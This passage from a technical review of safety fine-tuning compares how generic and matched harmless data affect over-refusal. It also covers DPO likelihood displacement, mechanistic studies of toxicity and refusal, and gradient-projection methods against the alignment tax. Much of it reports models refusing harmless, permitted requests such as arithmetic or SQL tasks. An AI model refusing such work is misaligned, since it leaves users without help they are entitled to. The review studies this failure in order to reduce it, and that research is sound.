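After supervised fine-tuning with generic data, the model refused almost every arithmetic problem. It probably kept most of its arithmetic ability, since learning to refuse is unlikely to erase such a basic skill. But Xue and colleagues counted refusals, not correct answers, so neither run shows whether the model also became worse at arithmetic.

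The trigger account explains the SQL result better than the GSM8K one. Xue and colleagues point out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary database terms that look risky in a safety context. But an arithmetic problem about apples shares almost nothing with a request to steal documents. A more plausible explanation for the GSM8K result is that the model learned to refuse by default, except on prompts resembling Alpaca's. Matched examples would prevent this too, because the model could not fit the data without attending to the harmful aim.

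The two sets of helpful data also differ in size and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the match. A smaller experiment comes closer to doing so. When Xue and colleagues built the helpful examples from level 2 rewordings of the triggers, the model refused 54.6% of the Koala requests, compared with 21.1% for the original triggers and 57.2% for Alpaca. Dropping one detail from each prompt removed nearly all of the benefit. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, and I would want to see it in more than one model before relying on it.

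The same pattern held for a Qwen 2.5 model. With generic data, it refused 30.4% of GSM8K problems and 74.1% of the SQL tasks. With matched data, those rates fell to 0% and 0.8%.

Matched data somewhat increased the rate of compliance with harmful prompts. In the supervised Llama 3 runs, the rate rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on Sorry-Bench and from 0% to between 2% and 3% on two other benchmarks. The increase was larger under reinforcement learning, where the model answered a quarter of the Sorry-Bench requests. Matched data did not eliminate over-refusal either. The supervised model still refused 56% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, up from 10% before training.

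The reinforcement learning runs also show that safety training need not make a model refuse nearly all arithmetic. Even with generic data, the model answered every GSM8K problem. It still refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests, so over-refusal stayed close to the harmful subjects. One likely reason is that this method penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, while the supervised runs had no such penalty.

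### What carries over to preference pairs

None of these runs used preference pairs. A typical safety pair has a harmful prompt, a refusal as the chosen response and a compliant answer as the rejected one. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the pair doesn't help the model separate the prompt's aim from its subject any more than a supervised example does. The equivalent of matched data is a second pair with a harmless prompt that looks similar, where the helpful answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.

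Wu and colleagues built 3,000 such pairs and used the same prompts for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. One of their three over-refusal tests was XSTest, a set of handwritten harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% of them at first and 55% after supervised training on safety data alone. Adding the harmless lookalikes reduced this to 7% with supervised fine-tuning and 5% with DPO, so most of the improvement came from the choice of prompts rather than the pair format. The DPO model also refused slightly fewer attacks in one jailbreak benchmark, 67% compared with 74% for the supervised version.

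Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, applied the two methods in sequence. They replaced the harmful phrases in a prompt with empty slots, then filled the slots with either harmful or harmless terms to make pairs of prompts with nearly identical wording. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then ran DPO on responses sampled from the fine-tuned models themselves. The table gives the share of harmless prompts from these pairs that each model refused and its GSM8K accuracy at the three stages.

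| Model | Harmless twins refused (before, supervised, DPO) | GSM8K accuracy (before, supervised, DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% | 63.3%, 50.3%, 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% | 80.2%, 72.8%, 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% | 83.0%, 75.6%, 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% | 84.0%, 67.9%, 68.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised over-refusal in three of the four models, even though the data paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. DPO then lowered it in all four, but Olmo's rate remained far above its starting point. GSM8K accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points, almost entirely during the supervised stage, and DPO did not restore it. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of their general instruction data may be responsible for the loss.

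Other studies found that preference training reduces over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model for Hausa, a West African language. The model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 11.0% after DPO, while still refusing every harmful test prompt. The paper attributes this result to DPO's contrast between a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer. That would explain why the model kept refusing harmful prompts, but not obviously why it refused fewer harmless ones. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2025), in *POROver*, used preference optimisation with answers from a stronger model and raised their usefulness score from 57.6% to 82.1% at a comparable level of safety.

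In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B did better after DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs than after DPO on the larger set of original preference data. A small Qwen model in the same study had an over-refusal rate of 69.2% after DPO, so preference training does not always prevent over-refusal. The principle that harmless examples should resemble harmful ones probably carries over to preference pairs. A direct test would repeat the comparison of Xue and colleagues with DPO, keeping the harmful pairs fixed and switching between generic and matched harmless pairs.

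Some methods for collecting harmless examples also leave out the most useful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, samples four responses to each from the model, and keeps a prompt if at least one response is not a refusal. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this keeps 91% of the prompts. It drops the other 9%, which the model refused all four times, although these are the clearest cases of over-refusal.

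### Refusing only part of a topic

A developer may want a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer the rest. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this with politics in *Safety for Whom?* They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same events. All five authors work for Multiverse Computing, which sells language models and so has a commercial interest in showing that it can fit refusals to a customer's policy.

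The harmful training set had about 40,000 political prompts, with refusals that Qwen3-8B itself wrote when instructed to refuse. After one attempt, 19.88% of the prompts had no acceptable refusal, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. For harmless prompts, the training objective penalised departures from the model's original behaviour. The method therefore used no preference pairs.

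Training on the refusals alone raised the refusal rate on harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%, but it also raised the rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 2% to 74%, even though most of XSTest has nothing to do with political persuasion. Unsafe responses on general harmfulness benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. With over-refusal that high, some of this improvement must come from refusing indiscriminately.

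López-Ávila and colleagues then added about 5,000 harmless prompts that share a topic with a harmful one. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful prompt asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of that policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. On 1,539 pairs kept out of training, the refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% for harmless prompts, but only from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. A second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern but still refused 28.7% of the harmless prompts.

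The improvement was limited to the subject of the training examples. In a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, the matched political prompts cut over-refusal near the political boundary from 53.0% to 4.6% but left the XSTest rate at 13.2%. Harmless general prompts answered by the model itself did lower the XSTest rate, as did innocent prompts with dangerous-sounding words. A developer who worries about virology would therefore probably need matched examples from virology rather than politics.

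The study covers one topic, and most of its results come from one model and one random seed. In a check with a second seed, XSTest rates differed by up to 8 percentage points. This difference is small compared with the main effects but large enough to make the finer comparisons unreliable. The WildGuard classifier both filtered the training responses and graded the refusals, so any mistakes it made could affect both steps.

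### When the caution is intended

Developers intend some refusals near a hazardous subject. A developer might accept that a model will turn away some legitimate virologists if this stops someone from building a weapon. SecureBio, for example, would reserve help with general virus engineering for verified researchers. On this view, a high refusal rate in virology may show that training did what the developer wanted.

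Matched pairs of prompts can test part of this claim, because they keep the subject the same and change the aim. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which adapts national security prompts to a South Korean setting, pairs each adversarial prompt with an innocent one that has similar keywords or a similar topic. A model that refuses both is reacting to the subject, while a model that refuses only the adversarial prompt can distinguish between the aims. Refusing both is a failure if the developer's policy is to refuse only harmful aims, but a success if the policy is to close the whole subject to the public.

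Evaluators also need prompts that a model ought to refuse, since a model that never refuses would get a perfect over-refusal score. Weidener and colleagues included 15 such prompts in their protein-design benchmark. Each had to be specific enough that a knowledgeable evaluator would independently agree that the model should refuse.

When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check their prompts, the experts endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still read as harmful. Olmo's final over-refusal rate of 19.8% is lower than the share of benign labels that the experts rejected, so some of those refusals may be reasonable. Disputed labels cannot explain why the rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4% during supervised fine-tuning, however, because the test prompts stayed the same.

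Labels on political prompts are even more open to dispute. Newspaper columnists regularly condemn how governments enforce refugee policy, and many people would want a model to help write such a column. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is a normative choice, not an objective fact. Their matched examples taught the model to follow the boundary they chose, and the same method would work just as well for one that most users would reject.

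## What preference optimisation changes inside the model

What a model learns from preference pairs depends on both the examples and the loss. The DPO loss can fall throughout training while the preferred response becomes less likely, which matters a lot when that response is a refusal.

### What the DPO loss rewards

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two copies of a model. One copy, π_ref, stays frozen, while training changes the parameters θ of the other, π_θ. For a prompt x and a response y, the log-ratio

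r(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

measures how far training has moved the response's log-probability. A value of 0 means no change, and −2 means that the response has become e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely.

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choices between two options. It puts the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R is a reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). DPO uses β r(x, y) as the reward and minimises the negative log-probability of the judge's actual choices:

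L = −log σ(β [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and β is a positive constant. A smaller β requires a wider gap between the two log-ratios to reach the same loss.

In this example, β = 0.1 and the preferred response is a refusal. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. If the refusal's log-ratio rises to 2 and the rejected response's falls to −8, the gap is 10 and the loss drops to −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313. The loss is the same if the two log-ratios fall to −2 and −12, because the gap is still 10. The refusal becomes 7.4 times more likely than before training in the first case and 7.4 times less likely in the second.

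The second case is plausible because the slope of the loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.02, the slope is ten times steeper for the rejected response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, because all probabilities add up to one.

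Suppose a model gives a polite refusal a probability of 40%, a blunt refusal 40% and a harmful answer 20%, and the training pair prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one. After training, the polite refusal has a probability of 30%, the blunt refusal 5% and the harmful answer 65%. The log-ratios for the two refusals are about −0.29 and −2.08, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.608 even though the harmful answer has become more likely.

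### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as a rewording, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

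Training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the response "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The geometry of the model's last layer explains this result. The layer scores each token by the dot product of the final hidden vector h with a vector for that token. A DPO step pushes h along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the vectors lie on one axis from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, which points towards agreement. Moving h one unit that way changes the scores by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but the only score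 that rises is that of "Yes".

For longer responses, the effect also depends on the hidden vectors at every token. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive the similarity score H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖² under the simplifying assumption that training can set the hidden vectors directly. In three models, training on sets of response pairs with higher scores produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had been suggested earlier as a predictor, did not predict displacement.

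The experiment on refusals used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than a harmful answer. If both responses were refusals or both were harmful, a separate reward model chose between them. Both were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Although no pair ranked a harmful answer above a refusal, DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

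Two changes prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also raised them, but by less. Refusals fell even when the researchers trained only on pairs of two harmful answers, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause of the drop.

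A large preference dataset could easily contain such pairs. The OLMo 2 recipe, for example, picks its preferred response without scoring harmlessness, so a harmful prompt that several candidate models refuse may yield two refusals. In principle, the reverse could also happen, and training on two helpful answers to a virology question might move probability towards refusing it. Razin and colleagues did not test harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained on responses sampled from the models themselves, and DPO lowered over-refusal in all four of their models, so this reversal is probably not typical.

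Later papers still treat displacement as unsolved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue. One group of fixes adds a term that keeps the preferred response likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) instead puts an adjustable weight on the rejected response's log-ratio. With an illustrative weight of 0.5, the two cases in the worked example no longer have equal losses. The loss is 0.437 when the preferred response becomes more likely and 0.513 when it becomes less likely, so training favours the first case.

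### Toxicity, and an explanation that needed correcting

The loss constrains a model's outputs, and many different changes to the weights could produce the same outputs. The best-known attempt to find out which changes DPO makes concerns toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used the fact that a feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons:

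output = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · k_i)

The vector x is the residual stream, k_i is a "key" that determines when neuron i responds, f is the activation function, and v_i is the "value" that the neuron writes back to the stream. Some value vectors promoted swear words and insults.

After DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors had not changed, and every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active, because small changes throughout the network had added up to an "offset" that moved the residual stream away from the region where their key vectors activate them. For example, if x · k_i was 1.5 and the offset subtracts 1.8, the neuron's activation falls to nearly zero, though v_i is still there. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed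 the toxic capability without removing it, and they were able to reactivate it.

Part of this account did not hold up when Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Lee, tested it in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They set the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations. If lower activation of these neurons explained DPO's effect, this should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced only 2.5% to 24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488.

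The rest came from small shifts across all feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO and the others wrote more, which left a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Giving all four groups their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The value vectors hardly changed in any model, which supports that part of the earlier account.

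The findings on toxicity may not carry over to refusals, because avoiding a swear word means choosing a different next word, whereas refusing means recognising what a request is for and declining it. Both studies checked fluency and word overlap on Wikipedia text, but neither tested domain capability. Experiments on refusals are needed to test whether DPO changes them in the same diffuse way. If it does, there may be no small set of refusal neurons to isolate, and neurons that store domain knowledge would receive slightly shifted input.

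### What happens to refusals

Tests on refusals from 2025 and 2026 are coarser, but they suggest that DPO mostly strengthens something already present. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* compares OLMo checkpoints in which a refusal direction exists after supervised fine-tuning and points almost the same way after DPO. Removing that direction from the model's activations reduced refusals much more in the DPO checkpoint than in the supervised one, so DPO seems to have made refusals depend more heavily on it. The comparison covers one model and 60 prompts, and it does not measure domain capability. The result fits Du and colleagues' finding that base models have a different refusal direction.

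There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows that, if the network behaves roughly linearly, DPO's effect on the hidden vectors is approximately

h_DPO(x) ≈ h_0(x) + α d

where h_0(x) is the vector before training, d is a fixed direction and α is its strength. The underlying identity is exact only at the token where the two responses first differ, and pairs that differ in different tokens need not share a direction. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, so the approximation probably suits them better than most preferences. For general preferences it is clearly incomplete. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), adding one fixed vector lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but a single vector could not capture preferences that depend on context.

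A purely fixed shift would cause over-refusal, because it would push harmless prompts towards refusal as much as harmful ones. To avoid this, the shift has to depend on the prompt, and matched harmless pairs presumably teach the model this dependence.

DPO's effect also depends on the weights it starts from. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compares six branches of one model, each trained on different text at the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, no other branch's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety branch's, but after the same DPO recipe, the safety branch refused significantly more than four of the other five. The DPO comparison used one random seed, but it suggests that DPO can bring out differences that supervised training leaves hidden, possibly in circuits inherited from pretraining.

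### The alignment tax as a conflict between gradients

Safety training often makes a model worse at arithmetic, even though changing its refusals need not have that effect. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on a general evaluation. They attribute part of it to conflicting gradients, but acknowledge that data quality, refusal calibration and other factors may contribute.

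Let g_safety be the gradient of the safety loss and g_capability the gradient of a capability loss, such as the loss on correct mathematics answers. A safety step with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η g_safety, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L_capability(θ − η g_safety) ≈ L_capability(θ) − η (g_safety · g_capability)

If the dot product of the safety and capability gradients is negative, a small gradient step on the safety loss raises the capability loss. For example, in a model with two parameters, g_safety = (−1, 2) and g_capability = (1, 0) have a dot product of −1, so a safety step with learning rate η = 0.1 raises the capability loss by about 0.1.

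Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that causes the conflict:

g_projected = g_safety − [(g_safety · g_capability) / ‖g_capability‖²] g_capability = (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The projected step leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order, but it lowers the safety loss by only about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the full step. This gap widens as the two gradients conflict more.

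### Three methods that project during training

The three methods below all change the updates as the model trains. (Researchers have also tried projection on finished weights, which raises different problems.)

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep each layer's outputs on general text nearly unchanged during safety training. Let W be a layer's weight matrix and let the columns of K be the vectors the layer receives when the model reads general text. An update Δ leaves the outputs on that text unchanged if ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK. For example, if the vectors had two dimensions and every column of K lay along the first axis, training could freely change how the layer responds to the second. Real inputs have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so the method treats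 directions in which K has only small components as free. The researchers built K from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, then trained the models by reinforcement learning with rewards from a safety classifier.

OGPSA, a method by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, works on gradients, as in the two-parameter example. Its main form computes one gradient on helpfulness data and one on truthfulness data, using about 200 examples of each. It removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients, which it recomputes every few steps. It works with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

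*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) projects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the capability gradient. If g_safety were (1, 2), for example, the step would already help capability, so SAVeR² would leave it unchanged, whereas OGPSA would still cut it to (0, 2). SAVeR² also trains on reasoning tasks alongside the safety data. The researchers applied the full method to reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

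The table shows selected results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, so higher scores mean safer responses. "Without projection" means ordinary DPO on safety data for the first two methods, and for SAVeR² it means the same recipe without the component that preserves reasoning.

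| Method and model | Test | Before | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Null-space, Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% |
| OGPSA, Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 67.3% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| OGPSA, Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 71.1% | 66.2% | 71.6% |
| OGPSA, Llama 3.1 8B | StrongReject | 56.6% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 92.8% | 90.6% | 93.1% |
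| SAVeR², DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | LiveCodeBench | 39.8% | 32.5% | 33.7% |

With null-space projection, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark, HarmBench, also fell from 7.5% to 0.18%. But the comparison with DPO changes the training method as well as the projection, so the gains may not all come from projection. Niu and colleagues ran a fairer test that kept the reinforcement learning the same. Without any constraint, the models became safe but lost general ability. A standard penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved ability but weakened safety, and projection largely avoided both problems. BFPO, an earlier method that mixes general data into training and uses no projection, preserved ability about as well, with 78.3% on GSM8K, but was less safe on most tests. The loss of ability also varies by model; for example, Qwen 2.5 7B lost only one point on GSM8K under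 DPO.

The average gain reported for OGPSA can mislead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculate it by averaging relative changes across ten benchmarks, and projection raised it from 19.74% to 32.98% in Llama when supervised training preceded DPO. Small differences on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, have a large effect on this average because the starting score is only 1.90%. Projection raised the SimpleQA score after training from 0.28% to 3.28%, which adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than the whole improvement. The individual scores are better evidence. They show that projection did protect performance on IFEval, but also that it made the StrongReject result 12 points worse in the DPO run.

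The SAVeR² ablation suggests that the projection component helps, but only by one to three points on these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model still lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench from its starting point, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax. The 14-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score rose slightly, while its MMLU score fell from 67.7% to 64.6%.

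### What a first-order guarantee leaves uncovered

A first-order guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps, so a real step can still change the capability loss. For example, if the capability loss is θ₁ + 2θ₂² and θ₂ starts at 0, the initial capability gradient is (1, 0), as before. With the earlier projected gradient of (0, 2), a step with η = 0.1 moves θ₂ to −0.2 and raises the capability loss by 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, although the first-order change is zero. A second identical step brings the total increase to 0.32.

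Sun, Liu and colleagues bound this remaining loss. If L is the largest rate at which the capability gradient can change along the way, the total tax is at most

(L/2) Σ η_t² ‖d_t‖²

where η_t is the learning rate at step t and d_t is the combined safety and reasoning update. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the bound if the updates stay the same size. The bound keeps the damage small only if L is small, and L is hard to determine for a large network.

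The example also shows why a protected direction goes out of date. After the first step, the capability gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, −0.8), so the old projection no longer removes the whole conflict. OGPSA's results fit this. With DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 3.35% when the method recomputed its reference gradients every five steps. It was 1.50% when the method never recomputed them, about the same as without projection.

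The null-space condition avoids this problem because, if ΔK were exactly zero in every layer, outputs on the sampled text would stay the same however large the step. But the condition covers only that text, and even there it holds only approximately. Niu and colleagues found that sampling more text preserved more ability but weakened safety, because fewer directions remained free for safety training.

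None of these guarantees covers over-refusal. When trained without harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, SAVeR² refused 47.67% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.67% for the starting model. Adding such examples lowered the rate to 22.33%, while average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. So protecting the reasoning gradient did not stop the model from refusing harmless prompts. All seven of the null-space study's safety benchmarks count harmful answers, so a model could improve on them by refusing indiscriminately.

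### Unfamiliar training text as a rival explanation

Training text in an unfamiliar style, rather than conflicting gradients, may be the main cause of the largest losses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 1,000 examples with short, fixed refusals. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 from 81.4% to 10.2%. The researchers suspected that accuracy fell because other models or people had written the training text in a style foreign to the model.

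They therefore had the model rephrase the safety reasoning and refusals in its own words before training on them. Average accuracy after training was 48.7%, while the average safety score fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. In another run, they raised the share of rephrased examples from none to all while keeping the total at 600, and reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is good evidence that the wording of refusals matters, separately from the decision to refuse.

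The two explanations are compatible. A model assigns unfamiliar text a low probability, so supervised training on it tends to produce large updates, which do more damage to any capability they conflict with. Rephrasing makes the updates smaller, while projection changes their direction. For DPO, sampling responses from the model itself also keeps the text familiar, but the sampling can produce the near-identical pairs that cause likelihood displacement.

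The trained models may still be able to solve some of the problems they got wrong. Xie and colleagues compared the trained models' answers to MATH-500 problems with the original model's answers and found little overlap in wording. They attribute this to stock safety phrases that the models had learned and kept repeating. They did not report how many of the errors were stock refusals, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2% came from refusals and how much from lost ability.

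Ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse, raising the average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They also caused heavy over-refusal. After training on ten examples from the fixed-refusal dataset, the model answered only 51.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 100%. With the full dataset, it answered 49.8%.

### General ability is not domain capability

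The projection studies measure mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge, so they are much more informative about coupling in arithmetic than in virology, medicine or network security.

MMLU includes questions on all three subjects, but the papers report only the average. If a model's virology score fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, an equally weighted average over 57 subjects would fall by about 0.35 points. That is about the size of the error margins Niu and colleagues report for MMLU. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use GPQA, which includes biology questions, but they report only a single score.

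Projection can also leave a domain entirely unprotected. If the earlier example had a third parameter, with g_safety = (−1, 2, −1), a protected gradient of (1, 0, 0) and a virology gradient of (0, 0, 1), projection would turn the safety gradient into (0, 2, −1), which still raises the virology loss. OGPSA's ablations are consistent with this. On Qwen, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting truthfulness raised it to 3.17%.

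A further weakness of SAVeR² is that it favours the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, to preserve as much of that gradient as possible. If virology questions conflict most with refusals about biology, the method would drop them first and protect the subjects that need it least. A developer who wants to protect virology would have to put virology questions in the reference set, keep them there, and probably accept slower progress on biological refusals.

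## Shared circuits and shared directions

The gradients of two tasks can conflict only where both tasks depend on the same parameters. How many parameters they share may depend on how the model first learned the tasks, long before safety training starts. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, using models small enough to examine internally.

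### Two copying tasks

Each model gets four short labeled strings and has to label a fifth. If "kqzbn" has the label k and "fhdsi" has the label f, the rule is to copy the first letter, so the label for "jaegm" is j. Under the other rule, which copies the last letter, the label would be m. The rule isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the four examples.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on both tasks. In balanced training, each task supplied half of the sequences throughout. In imbalanced training, copy-last supplied 90% of them at first, and its share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 imbalanced models learned to apply the right rule to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 balanced models did. The other 78 got stuck at around 50% accuracy, which is what a model gets by copying the first or last letter at random.

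The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one of the tasks by producing a special refusal token. The task to be refused made up 90% of the training sequences, and the task to be kept made up the other 10%, with its normal answers. The imbalanced models rarely refused the kept task at any point in training. The balanced models often refused it early in training, which lowered their accuracy on it, but they later recovered. The result was the same whichever task the models had to refuse.

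The models' internal vectors help to explain the difference. Before refusal training, the final-layer vectors for matching prompts from the two tasks had a cosine similarity close to 1 in the balanced models and close to 0 in the imbalanced ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that refusal training changes only the vector w that scores the refusal token, and that the two prompts have vectors h_refused and h_kept of length one. A step that adds η h_refused to w raises the refusal score of the first prompt by η and that of the second by

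η (h_refused · h_kept)

When the two vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the tasks share nearly all the cues that trigger refusal, and the kept task gets 95% of the increase in score, whereas it would get none at a cosine of 0. The kept examples can lower the score again, but slowly, because they can only use the small part in which the vectors differ.

### Refusal inside the task's own circuit

To find out where the models performed each task, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention before any refusal training, by replacing its output with its average. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. These add up to almost 100%, which suggests that the models could still copy a letter but could no longer select the right one. In the imbalanced models, accuracy fell to 2.06% on copy-first and stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. Copying the last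 letter seems to have become a default that works without second-layer attention, which overrides it when the examples show first-letter copying.

A second test, activation patching, checks whether a component carries the information about the rule. The researchers took a prompt and changed the labels of its four examples to fit the other rule, which made the model give the other answer. They then ran the changed prompt again but gave one component the activation it had on the original prompt. The recovery score is

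recovery = (accuracy_patched − accuracy_changed) / (accuracy_original − accuracy_changed)

The table shows average scores for two components of the second layer: the keys, which help determine how much attention each token receives, and the input to the feed-forward network. A score of 100% means that the component alone restores the original answers.

| Test before refusal training | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last |
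|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without second-layer attention | 51.9% | 42.9% | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Recovery from the attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Recovery from the feed-forward input | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

The balanced models used the attention keys for both tasks. The imbalanced models relied mainly on the keys for copy-first and on the feed-forward network for copy-last, but the two routes overlapped, and the scores varied a lot between models.

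The same technique can show which components cause refusals after refusal training. A model trained to refuse copy-first should still answer a copy-last prompt. The researchers ran the model on a copy-last prompt but replaced one component's activation with its activation from the matching copy-first prompt. If the model then refuses, that component carries the signal to refuse. In the balanced models, the attention keys were enough to cause refusals and the feed-forward network contributed nothing. In the imbalanced models, the keys, the feed-forward network and the values (the vectors that attention copies forward) all contributed. Refusal training had therefore built on the components that already performed the tasks, instead of adding a separate check at the output. In the balanced models, refusal used the attention keys, which were also the only route for the task the model was still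 meant to perform.

Across many training settings, models with more specialised circuits over-refused less. This also held in the rare settings where balanced training produced specialised circuits, so the circuits are a more likely cause of the lower over-refusal than the training order.

These models are tiny, though, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and the balanced results come from the 22 unusual models that learned both tasks. It is also unclear which condition real pretraining resembles. Web text resembles the balanced condition in that it mixes harmless and dangerous virology at every stage, but it contains far more of the harmless kind. In a smaller test, a constant mixture of 85% and 15% also reduced over-refusal.

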